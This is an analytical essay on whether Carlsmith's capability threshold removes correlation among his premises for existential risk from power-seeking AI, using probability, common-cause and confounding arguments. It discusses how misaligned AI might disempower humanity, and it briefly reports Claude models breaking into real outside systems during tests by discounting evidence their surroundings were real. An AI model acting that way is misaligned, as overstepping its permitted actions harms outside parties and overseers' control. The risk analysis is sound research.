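# Does Conditioning on a Capability Threshold Remove the Correlation Between AI Risk Premises?

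## Carlsmith's six premises and the capability threshold

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have and gain so much of it that humanity never regains control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the route to that outcome into six premises, estimates the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities. The later premises are conditional on AI having passed a certain level of capability. This condition may remove the correlation that capability would otherwise create among them, or differences in capability above that level may keep them correlated. If they stay correlated, a forecaster who judges each premise separately, without accounting for their shared dependence on capability, could get the total wrong. If more capable systems are both harder to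 align and harder to stop, the total will be too low. If capability instead makes one premise more likely and another less likely, for instance because very powerful systems frighten companies into caution, the total will be too high.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's profile of him, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude.

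### What counts as an APS system

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems: advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has to have all three properties.

- *Advanced capability*: it does better than the best people at some group of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. His examples include science, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
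- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out in order to reach objectives, and it bases the plans on a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the models behind its plans show, reasonably accurately, what would follow from getting and keeping power over people and over the real world.

Many smaller programs working together can have the first property if, between them, they more or less fully automate the task. Having it for one group of powerful tasks is enough, so an APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent or even match people at every task.

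Carlsmith doesn't require any particular internal mechanism for the other two properties. He asks only whether a system comes close enough to ordinary human planning, such as working out a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, for the same sort of prediction to work. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, is a planner by this standard. A thermostat isn't, and neither is a language model that writes a fine business plan on request, unless it chooses its words to advance some objective.

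Requiring strategic awareness excludes more systems. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, plans its moves but models only the game. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions when it planned.

The capability part of the condition picks out systems whose power-seeking, taken together, would be worth taking seriously as a route to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. A chess program that wanted money would not be much of a threat. The other two parts are there because of an argument that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Power, in Carlsmith's sense, is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal in a given environment, such as money or computing power. An agent therefore has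 some reason to want power almost whatever its final goal is. But the argument applies only to an agent that plans toward goals and can see that power would help. A system that makes no plans has no use for power as a means, and a planner that knows only a Go board can't recognize that a bigger data center would help it.

The condition is also why Carlsmith worries more about this kind of failure than about accidents in general. A capable planner with bad objectives would work against the people who wanted to contain it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

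These three properties form the capability threshold, the minimum that a system must meet to count as APS. Carlsmith sets it low on purpose and admits that it is imprecise. Other writers begin in a similar way, so the question about correlation isn't peculiar to Carlsmith's report. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, starts from the precondition that some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, then limits the claims about misalignment and power-seeking to "capable" systems. The first of the five claims in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* is that humans will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals.

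### Six conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings, and a commuter's bus runs late on 50% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones. In symbols, P(late | rain) = 0.5, where the bar means "given". Over all mornings, the bus is late 22% of the time (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1).

The commuter gets both rain and a late bus on 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of mornings. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 0.3 × 0.22, or 6.6%, which is less than half the true figure because rain makes a late bus more likely.

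The chain rule extends the correct calculation to more events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the commuter misses a connecting train on 80% of the mornings with both rain and a late bus, then all three happen on 12% of mornings (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). This rule is exact however strongly the events depend on one another, so correlation is no objection to multiplying six conditional probabilities. The result is wrong only if someone uses an unconditional probability, such as the 22% here, instead of the conditional 50%.

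Carlsmith's credences, or degrees of belief, follow this pattern. Each one after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives exist to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. *Misalignment premise*: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
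| 4. *Deployment premise*: some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. *Disempowerment premise*: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. Multiplying his six credences gives the product estimate, an overall probability of about 5%.

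Premises 3, 4 and 5 account for most of the reduction. Premises 1 and 2 leave about an even chance, and the next three multiply to 10.4%, which cuts that chance by a factor of nearly ten. These three are also the premises most likely to be correlated through capability. If their true joint probability were 20%, with everything else unchanged, the total would be nearly 10%.

Carlsmith cautions readers not to give the numbers too much weight. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

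In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall probability to above 10%, at least double the original figure. He revised only the total, so the note doesn't show which premises he had come to think more likely, or whether he had changed his mind about how they depend on each other. The next year Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, to estimate the six premises, and their overall probability was 1%. Carlsmith (2023) reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he had moved somewhat in their direction but not heavily.

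His most recent figure is vaguer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's whole future. This fits the 2022 revision, but it has no 2070 deadline and no breakdown by premise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Capability as a common cause

A common cause is a factor that influences several events and so makes them correlated. Capability is a natural candidate because Carlsmith refers to it when he explains his credences for premises 3, 4 and 5.

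On misalignment, he writes that a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact to determine whether it will in practice avoid unintended power-seeking. A developer who can limit what a system is able to do has one more way of keeping it safe. He leaves a 35% chance that the deployment premise is false, partly because the misaligned systems might have limited capabilities or short time horizons, and so do less damage. On disempowerment, he says that whether a bid for power succeeds depends on both the system's absolute capability and the strength of the opposition. He adds that misaligned APS systems could fall almost anywhere in the large range between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable". A system that beats the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, may still lose to the best human organizations with the best available technology.

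So one quantity affects three credences. Carlsmith reasons similarly in an invented example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), where a person is unsure whether a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". The person calculates an overall probability of doom by averaging the probabilities for the cases where it is and isn't, weighted by how likely each case is. The result is 42%, and the person has an 80% chance of becoming more worried once the model arrives. The figures are only illustrative, but they are based on the assumption that risk varies with how capable the systems prove to be.

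A candidate common cause produces a positive correlation only if it makes the premises more or less likely together, and it may not. Carlsmith expects that a world with APS systems will also have much better ways to detect and resist bad behavior by AI, some of them built with AI. This means a future with stronger misaligned systems might also have stronger defenses against them.

On an optimistic view, the structure of the argument already removes the correlation that capability creates between the premises. The possibility that AI stays too weak to matter enters only at premise 1, which has a 35% chance of being false. Every later premise assumes that APS systems are feasible. A forecaster might think that weak AI would be easy both to align and to stop. Across all possible futures, that belief would strongly correlate the misalignment premise with the disempowerment premise. But by premise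 3, the forecaster has already set aside the futures with only weak AI. On this view, the remaining uncertainty in premises 3 to 5 is about engineering, corporate judgment and politics rather than capability.

Part of this must be right, since the difference between futures with and without APS systems can't correlate premises that all assume such systems. Whether the rest is right depends on how much capability can still vary among systems that qualify, and how much that variation matters. The commuter who knows it is raining still doesn't know how hard, and that may affect both the bus and the connecting train.

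Carlsmith does not claim that the threshold settles the question of correlation. He lists three biases that can affect any estimate built from many conditional steps. First, people may find it hard to imagine properly updating on the earlier premises being true, and may therefore treat the premises as "less correlated than they are". Second, if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise lowers the total, which is one reason critics say that multi-step estimates are too low. Third, the conclusion can be true even when some premises are false. For example, systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith accepts this last point, calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two to cover such cases. He also points out that an argument with very few premises can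 hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

To address the first two biases, Carlsmith reruns the argument with fewer steps. In a three-premise version, he gives 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to the misalignment premise without the assumption of strong incentives, and 20% to misaligned systems then disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. But he says he tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, so their agreement is not an independent check, and he doubts that rerunning the argument does much to remove the biases. He also tried drawing the premise probabilities at random from ranges. This narrowed the spread of results a little, but he notes that the method misses some kinds of correlation.

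Carlsmith's credences clearly allow for some of the correlation. He says that the deployment premise becomes a lot more likely once premises 2 and 3 are true, and that things look "dire" once misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. He explains the first increase by saying that people would then be building misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy. He doesn't say that the truth of the earlier premises should also change one's estimate of how capable the systems are, but the chain rule requires that update as well. A forecaster who reaches premise 5 has to assume that APS systems exist and that some have escaped adequate correction for long enough to do damage on the scale of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is evidence about how far above the capability threshold they are.

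## What can still vary once the threshold is met

The definition of an APS system sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Assuming that such systems exist therefore leaves largely open how capable the best of them are, how many there are and what they are good at.

### A floor with no ceiling

Carlsmith's threshold is low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even when they act together, and he asks readers to keep this in mind when they assign probabilities. He was looking for a threshold that is necessary for danger, and he accepts that it isn't sufficient. He has not heard of a good threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists.

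The doubt seems reasonable, because the skills needed to gain power change along with society and technology. A hacker who could break into most computers in 2021 might fail against the defenses of 2040, so no fixed level of skill marks the point where danger begins.

The other two parts of the definition, strategic awareness and planning, are also minimums. Carlsmith notes that strategic awareness comes in degrees. A system meets the requirement whether it foresees the results of gaining power only as well as people do or far better than any person. Planning can resemble human planning more or less closely, and a system might plan only when given certain inputs.

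Toward the "arbitrarily capable" end of the range, Carlsmith warns against ruling out strategies people can't foresee, but also against assuming that a misaligned system would have every ability physics allows. He personally prefers a stricter definition of the threshold, under which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. A stricter definition would exclude many weak systems, but it wouldn't limit what developers might build ten years later.

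### Four kinds of variation

Residual capability variation, the differences that remain possible above the threshold, comes in four kinds.

Capability can still differ between possible futures that meet the threshold. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, includes replies from Carlsmith. In them, he thought it plausible that a model with 10^16 parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) would think far better than one with 10^15. If so, a single round of scaling could take developers from a system that barely meets the threshold to one well beyond human ability; otherwise, the same round would bring a modest improvement. A forecaster doesn't know which of these will happen.

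Capability can also differ between systems in the same future. In a September 2026 system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model substantially outperforms its Claude Opus 5 model on almost all the card's cybersecurity tests. A developer can also release one model in more than one form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos.

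Capability can also grow over time. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A forecaster's estimate of the systems' capability made in March would have been out of date by autumn.

Finally, one system can be much better at some skills than at others. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the same OpenAI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A system might also excel at hacking but be poor at persuasion. Carlsmith imagines an APS system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It could be about as useful for curing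 cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. But he doesn't think specialization makes a system safe, since a system skilled only at hacking could copy itself onto computers around the world, and one skilled only at science could design a virus.

Of the four kinds of variation, only the differences between possible futures are uncertainty for a forecaster. If forecasters knew exactly which systems would exist in each year up to 2070 and what each could do, the systems would still differ from one another, but capability would no longer make the premises correlated. The other three kinds matter because they are the ways futures differ. For example, one future may have a few strong systems and another thousands of middling ones.

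Capability also consists of different skills, so it may not act as a single common cause. Suppose hacking ability mostly determines whether AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, while control of factories and skill at organizing people mostly determine whether they can take over permanently. The two premises will be strongly correlated if those abilities tend to improve together, but if they improve separately, a forecaster can infer less about the takeover from knowing that the damage has happened.

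### Which systems the premises depend on

The deployment premise requires only that some APS systems collectively do the damage, and the disempowerment premise requires only that some of the power-seeking grows far enough in aggregate. Neither depends on how the average system behaves. Either premise can still be true if a thousand systems are harmless and one much stronger system does the damage alone.

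This gives the most capable systems a large influence on both premises. It also makes the number of systems important. Suppose each of *N* deployed systems has a probability *p* of a disastrous failure, independently of the others. The probability of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* at 1%, the probability of at least one failure is about 10% for ten systems and about 63% for a hundred. These figures assume that systems fail independently, which is unrealistic. Copies of one model share the same training and may fail in the same situation, so ten thousand copies offer far fewer than ten thousand separate chances of failure. But any copies that fail may fail together, and their combined damage counts toward the premise.

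Large numbers of AI systems can also make up for a lack of individual strength. Carlsmith argues that many misaligned systems of similar ability, competing in some ways and cooperating in others, could leave humans without power even if no single AI dominates the world. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have lost out to humans although no single human or institution rules the world. Some of the AI systems may side with humans, so a larger number doesn't always mean more danger.

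Assuming that at least one APS system is feasible does not determine how capable the strongest future systems will be or how many AI systems will exist. Both factors affect each of the two premises.

### What the 2070 deadline adds

Because the later premises share a deadline, the arrival date of APS systems is another influence they have in common, even for someone who is certain about how fast capability grows.

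Two futures in which AI improves at the same rate after crossing the threshold can still differ in when they cross it. APS systems might become feasible in 2030 in one and in 2065 in the other. Premise 1 is true in both, but the first has forty years of growth above the threshold before the 2070 deadline and the second has five. In the first, developers can build many more generations of systems, and there is more time for a failure to do serious damage and for that damage to grow into a permanent loss of human power. In the second, a trillion-dollar failure in 2069 would have only a year to grow into such a loss.

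Carlsmith says that a later deadline, or assuming sufficiently advanced systems, would raise his numbers. Early arrival may also be a sign that AI is improving quickly, in which case there would be faster growth as well as more years of it before the deadline.

Early arrival also means less time to prepare. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, came after 2070. But Carlsmith expects researchers to spend years working with systems that are APS enough to provide real data about alignment. If they learn quickly, an early start might make later, more powerful systems safer.

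### Picturing a different system for each premise

Premise 1 becomes true as soon as it is possible to build any APS system. The misalignment premise compares how hard two kinds of APS system are to build, so a reader is likely to think of a typical one. The disempowerment premise depends heavily on the strongest systems. A reader can easily picture a different system for each premise without noticing, and the product of the probabilities then doesn't describe any single system.

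Here is an invented example with two levels of capability, leaving out the other premises.

| | Barely qualifying system | Vastly superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misalignment | 20% | 60% |
| Probability of disempowerment, given misalignment | 5% | 80% |
| Product | 1% | 48% |

A reader who pictures the weak system when estimating misalignment and the strong one when estimating disempowerment gets 20% × 80%, or 16%. The opposite mix gives 60% × 5%, or 3%. Neither figure is right for either system. Someone unsure which level to expect should calculate the risk for each system separately, 1% for the weak one and 48% for the strong one, and then average the two, weighted by the probability of each level, which would give 16% only by coincidence.

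Philosophers call this mistake equivocation, the use of one term in two senses within an argument. It can also happen when two people compare estimates. Soares says he is using his own concept of "AI systems worth worrying about" in place of Carlsmith's. He means systems whose chains of thought are long and deep enough to reach what he calls "the Scary Stuff", such as designing nanomachines that could kill everyone. His class is broader in one respect, because he defines planning more loosely and thinks strategic awareness matters less, but the systems in it must be much more capable.

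For the three-premise version, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's result is about 5%. Soares suspects that his substitution affects the last of the three, because he believes the systems people deploy will come from "a scarier class". Some of the gap may therefore exist because he and Carlsmith are estimating different things. That can't explain all of it, because a more demanding class should be *less* likely to arrive by 2070, yet Soares gives its arrival 85% against Carlsmith's 65%. He also expects institutions to respond much less competently than Carlsmith does.

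Soares at least considers the same class of systems throughout. But it would be a mistake to combine Carlsmith's credence that APS systems will arrive with Soares's credence that "they" would disempower humanity.

They also disagree about where systems will fall above the threshold. Soares thinks few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, and that developers might pass through that range in a weekend. Carlsmith expects capabilities to increase more gradually. But he replied that he had some sympathy for Soares's point and had been considering changing premise 5 to reflect "greater correlation" between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. This concession is significant because the premises about damage and disempowerment both already assume APS systems.

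A related criticism concerns kinds of intelligence rather than levels. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument for existential risk from AI that has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and humans would be unable to control it. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI needs general intelligence like a human's, but more of it, to escape control. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

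Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They argue that a generally intelligent AI could reflect on its goals as people do, and might give up a bad one. A purely instrumental AI might be superhuman at chess but never consider anything beyond the game. To become a threat, it would have to consider the wider world, for example by realizing that it can't win if someone turns it off. They see no principled reason why an AI able to think that far wouldn't also ask whether winning was worth it.

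The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that wants paperclips can ask whether it should want something else, but it would judge the answer by the number of paperclips. Changing the goal would usually mean fewer of them, so it keeps the goal. The one serious exception Häggström allows is that there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and that motivate any agent who knows them. He is skeptical of this but doesn't give it zero probability.

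Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis on similar grounds. A superintelligent system could know which goals are moral and be able to reconsider its own, but if its only final goal has nothing to do with morality, it would have no reason to change that goal in most situations.

I think these replies answer the charge of invalidity, because an AI can be able to question a goal without having a reason to drop it. Carlsmith's argument is also less exposed to the charge, because his definition of an APS system, which every premise uses, already includes the wider view of the world. But the dispute does bear on correlation. If Müller and Cannon were right that greater intelligence tends to improve an AI's goals, the systems most able to disempower humanity would be among the least likely to try. Greater capability would then make the misalignment premise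 less likely and the disempowerment premise more likely.

### Do the AI systems of late 2026 qualify?

When Carlsmith published his report in 2021, APS systems were a forecast. Each part of the definition can now be compared with real systems.

The evidence from science for *advanced capability* is strong. In testing before their November 2026 release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, according to Anthropic. They also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Earlier that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller.

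The definition also requires full automation of the tasks, which is the harder part. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so they don't fully automate AI research. But an AI only has to automate one group of powerful tasks, such as hacking or some branch of science, and can be unreliable elsewhere. On a natural reading, the best systems of late 2026 meet this part of the definition or come very close, though someone who requires the complete automation of a whole profession could still say they don't meet it.

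*Agentic planning* is the clearest case. An agent that finishes several hours of research without help has to keep pursuing an objective, choose steps toward it and change its plan when a step fails. Carlsmith doesn't require goals that last beyond the task, so planning still counts when a person assigns the work.

*Strategic awareness* is harder to judge. Today's leading models can explain at least as well as most people what more computing power would make possible, or what might happen if an AI resisted shutdown. In an APS system, this knowledge must also shape the system's plans, and it is less certain how far it does so in today's models.

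Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's September assessment concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The models could clearly plan and act in the real world, but the incidents are weaker evidence of strategic awareness, because the models were pursuing the test's goals and misjudged their own situation. Partly because of such disclosures, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

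A well-behaved system can still count as APS. Carlsmith told Soares that a perfect butler would, since it makes plans in pursuit of objectives and understands the world it works in. The later premises address whether a system is aligned.

The threshold is met or nearly met, so premise 1, to which Carlsmith gave 65% in 2021, now deserves a probability close to 100%. If his other credences stayed the same, this would raise the product from 5.1% to 7.9%. But they should probably change too, because his 2021 figures for the later premises had to cover every arrival date up to 2070. Arrival around 2026 leaves about 44 years before that deadline, close to the longest period of growth above the threshold that he could have had in mind.

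It also weakens the optimistic view of correlation, which relies on premise 1 to exclude the futures where AI stays weak. In 2021 there were many such futures to exclude. By late 2026, the feasibility of APS systems is already known or nearly known, so assuming it leaves a forecaster with almost as much uncertainty about future capability as before.

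## When conditioning on a threshold removes a correlation

Uncertainty about capability above the threshold can make the later premises correlated, depending on how each premise's probability changes with capability. The basic idea comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time* (1956).

### Screening off

Reichenbach considered pairs of events that happen together more often than chance would predict, although neither causes the other. He held that such events have a common cause, and that the correlation disappears once we know whether the common cause occurred. The common cause then screens off the events from each other. In symbols, C screens off A from B if

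P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies numbers. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill when it is tainted and a 10% chance when it isn't, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with tainted food, both fall ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8. Someone who knows the food was tainted therefore learns nothing more about whether the leading lady is ill from hearing that the leading man is.

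Food in this example is either tainted or not, but capability comes in degrees. Suppose the food is mildly tainted on half of the tainted nights and severely tainted on the other half, and each actor independently falls ill with probability 60% in the mild case and 100% in the severe one. Each actor's average chance of illness on a tainted night is still 80%, but both now fall ill on 68% of those nights (the average of 36% and 100%) instead of 64%. If we learn that the leading man is ill, severe contamination becomes more likely, which raises the leading lady's chance of illness from 80% to 85%. The two illnesses therefore remain correlated when we know only that the food was tainted.

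The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point in general terms. When a common cause has many possible values, each exact value should screen off its effects from one another, but there is no reason to expect a broader category of values to do so. "At least as capable as an APS system" is such a category, since it covers systems that barely qualify and vastly superhuman ones.

A category can still screen off the effects if nothing relevant varies within it. The encyclopedia's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains that a common cause produces a correlation only if it has some chance of occurring and some chance of not occurring. The presence of atoms, for example, can't produce a correlation because atoms are always present. Similarly, the optimistic view of the APS threshold requires at least one of the premises to be unaffected by further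 differences in capability once the threshold is met.

### The covariance that remains

The covariance of two events is the amount by which the probability of both exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, it is

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y]

where E means the average weighted by probability. It is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

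Let C be the capability of the strongest AI systems before 2070, t the capability threshold, and M the misalignment premise. The disempowerment premise presupposes that AI systems seek power, so let D be a reworded version, the claim that AI systems would succeed in permanently disempowering humanity if they tried. The response curves m(c) and p(c) give the probabilities of M and D at capability c.

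Assume for now that M and D are independent at any fixed capability, so that someone who knew the exact value of C would learn nothing about one from the other:

P(M and D | C = c) = m(c) × p(c)

A forecaster who knows only that C is at least *t* has to average over the values that C might take:

- P(M | C ≥ t) = E[m(C) | C ≥ t]
- P(D | C ≥ t) = E[p(C) | C ≥ t]
- P(M and D | C ≥ t) = E[m(C) × p(C) | C ≥ t]

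Subtracting the product of the first two lines from the third gives the covariance left after conditioning on the threshold:

P(M and D | C ≥ t) − P(M | C ≥ t) × P(D | C ≥ t) = Cov(m(C), p(C) | C ≥ t)

Of the two invented systems in the previous section, one has misalignment at 20% and disempowerment at 5%, and the other has them at 60% and 80%. If the two levels are equally likely, misalignment averages 40% and disempowerment 42.5%, which multiply to 17%. The true joint probability is the average of 1% and 48%, or 24.5%. The covariance is therefore 7.5 percentage points, although both systems meet the threshold.

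Conditioning on the threshold removes some of the correlation in this example. We can add a 35% chance that AI stays too weak to count as APS, in line with Carlsmith's 2021 credence, and assume that M and D are both false in that case. The correlation coefficient, which rescales covariance to lie between −1 and 1, is then 0.45 across all futures and 0.31 among those that meet the threshold.

The covariance is never negative if both curves rise with capability. This follows from a result known as Chebyshev's association inequality, which has a short proof. Imagine drawing two capabilities, C and C′, independently from the same distribution above the threshold, and consider the product

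(m(C) − m(C′)) × (p(C) − p(C′))

If both curves rise, the more capable draw has at least as high a value on each curve. The two brackets then never have opposite signs, so neither their product nor its average can be negative. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this average is twice the covariance of m(C) and p(C).

The proof also shows that, for rising curves, the covariance is zero only if capability doesn't vary above the threshold or one of the curves is flat over the whole range that capability might cover. If the curves rise in different places, the covariance is still positive, though it may be small. For example, misalignment might become more likely just above the threshold and then level off, while disempowerment becomes more likely only at far higher levels. A system near the bottom of the range and one near the top would still differ on both curves.

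If one curve rises while the other falls, the two brackets never have the same sign, and the covariance is zero or negative. Swapping the misalignment figures in the example, to 60% for the weaker system and 20% for the stronger one, changes the covariance from plus 7.5 points to minus 7.5. If a curve rises over part of the range and falls over another, the inequality doesn't apply, and the covariance may have either sign, depending on how likely each part of the range is.

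### How much variation a threshold removes

Suppose both response curves are straight lines over the relevant range, with slopes *a* and *b*. The remaining covariance is then

a × b × Var(C | C ≥ t)

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread equal to the square of the standard deviation. In this simple case, a threshold that leaves 36% of the variance in capability also leaves 36% of the covariance. How much it leaves depends on the shape of the distribution and on where the threshold cuts it.

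| Distribution of capability | Position of the threshold | Variance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% of the distribution is above it | 94% |
| Normal | 65% of the distribution is above it | 46% |
| Normal | At the mean | 36% |
| Normal | One standard deviation above the mean | 20% |
| Exponential | Anywhere | 100% |
| Pareto, with finite variance | Twice the minimum value | 400% |

For a normal distribution, or bell curve, the share of the variance that remains is 1 + zλ − λ², where *z* is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the threshold, and λ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* divided by the area under the curve to the right of *z*. With the threshold at the mean, this share is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%. A higher threshold leaves less variance because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly, so most cases that pass a high threshold pass it narrowly.

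The 65% row matches Carlsmith's 2021 credence in premise 1. If capability were normally distributed, conditioning on premise 1 would have removed slightly more than half of its variance. The 99% row is closer to the situation in late 2026, when the best systems meet or nearly meet the threshold. In that row, conditioning removes only 6% of the variance.

An exponential distribution loses no variance, because it is memoryless. Radioactive decay works this way. An atom that has survived for an hour has the same distribution of remaining lifetimes as it had at the start. If capability followed an exponential distribution, the distance by which it exceeded the threshold would have the same spread wherever the threshold was. A Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large fortunes, has an even heavier tail. Its variance above a threshold grows with the square of the threshold, so doubling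 the threshold quadruples the variance. If a forecaster using this distribution learned that AI had passed a high threshold, they would become *less* sure, in absolute terms, of how capable it will be.

Capability has no natural unit, so it would be a mistake to try to settle which row describes AI. One person might measure capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, and another by how many times that length has doubled. If the first measure follows a Pareto distribution, the second follows an exponential one. Raising the threshold then increases the variance of the first measure and leaves the variance of the second unchanged, although both people are describing the same futures.

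The choice of scale doesn't affect the values of the response curves. If misalignment has a 60% probability in some future, relabeling the horizontal axis doesn't change that. The correlation therefore depends on how much m(C) and p(C) vary, and whether they vary together. A narrow range of capability can matter a great deal if both curves are steep, while a wide range matters little if one curve is nearly flat across it, which could happen if AI systems just above the threshold were already almost certain to succeed in any bid for power.

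The covariance also can't exceed a quarter of the product of the two curves' ranges. In the example with two systems, the curves span 40 and 75 percentage points, so the limit is 0.4 × 0.75 / 4, or 7.5 points. The example reaches this limit because it puts half the probability at each extreme. If the probability of misalignment varied by only 5 points across capability levels above the threshold, the covariance would be less than one point, however uncertain capability was. A forecaster who thinks the threshold removes the correlation therefore needs to argue only that at least one of the curves is nearly flat, and doesn't need to know how capable AI will be.

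### Splitting a continuous variable into classes

Medical statisticians have dealt with a version of this problem, called residual confounding, for decades. Suppose a researcher compares the death rates of pipe smokers and non-smokers, and the pipe smokers are older on average. Age is then a confounder, a common cause that can make two things look related when one doesn't affect the other, or distort the size of a real effect. The researcher might split everyone into two classes, under 60 and 60 or over, and compare smokers with non-smokers within each class. But the smokers in the older class may still be older on average than the non-smokers in it, which would leave some of the bias in the comparison.

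If the death rate rises with age in a straight line of slope β, the bias in the raw comparison is

β × (mean age of smokers − mean age of non-smokers)

After the split, the remaining bias is β times the average of the age differences within the classes, with each class weighted by its share of the people. When age follows a normal distribution in both groups and the groups differ only slightly, the fraction of the bias that remains is approximately

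Σ w_k × Var(age | class k) / Var(age)

where w_k is the share of people in class *k*. The statistician William Cochran calculated in 1968 how much a researcher gains from more classes. Two equal classes remove about 64% of the bias and five remove about 90%. The 36% that two classes leave is the same figure as for a normal distribution cut at its mean, because each class is half of a bell curve.

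Later work on propensity scores found something similar. A propensity score is a person's estimated probability of receiving a treatment, given their measured characteristics. According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, splitting people into five equal groups by this score removed over 90% of the bias from each of the characteristics used to construct it. Akers (2010) simulated 3 to 20 groups with samples of 100 to 50,000 people and found that using more than five groups could reduce the bias further, especially in large samples.

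Cochran's result for five classes doesn't apply to the APS threshold, even if the threshold picks out the most capable fifth of possible futures. His 90% is an average over all five classes. In a normal distribution, the middle fifth keeps only about 2% of the original variance because it has a boundary on each side, while the top fifth has no upper boundary and keeps about 22%. The futures above the APS threshold also form a class with no upper boundary.

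### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced a version of this problem that is even closer to the case of the AI risk premises. They hoped to make safety-critical systems such as flight controls more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. If each of two versions failed on one input in a thousand, and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

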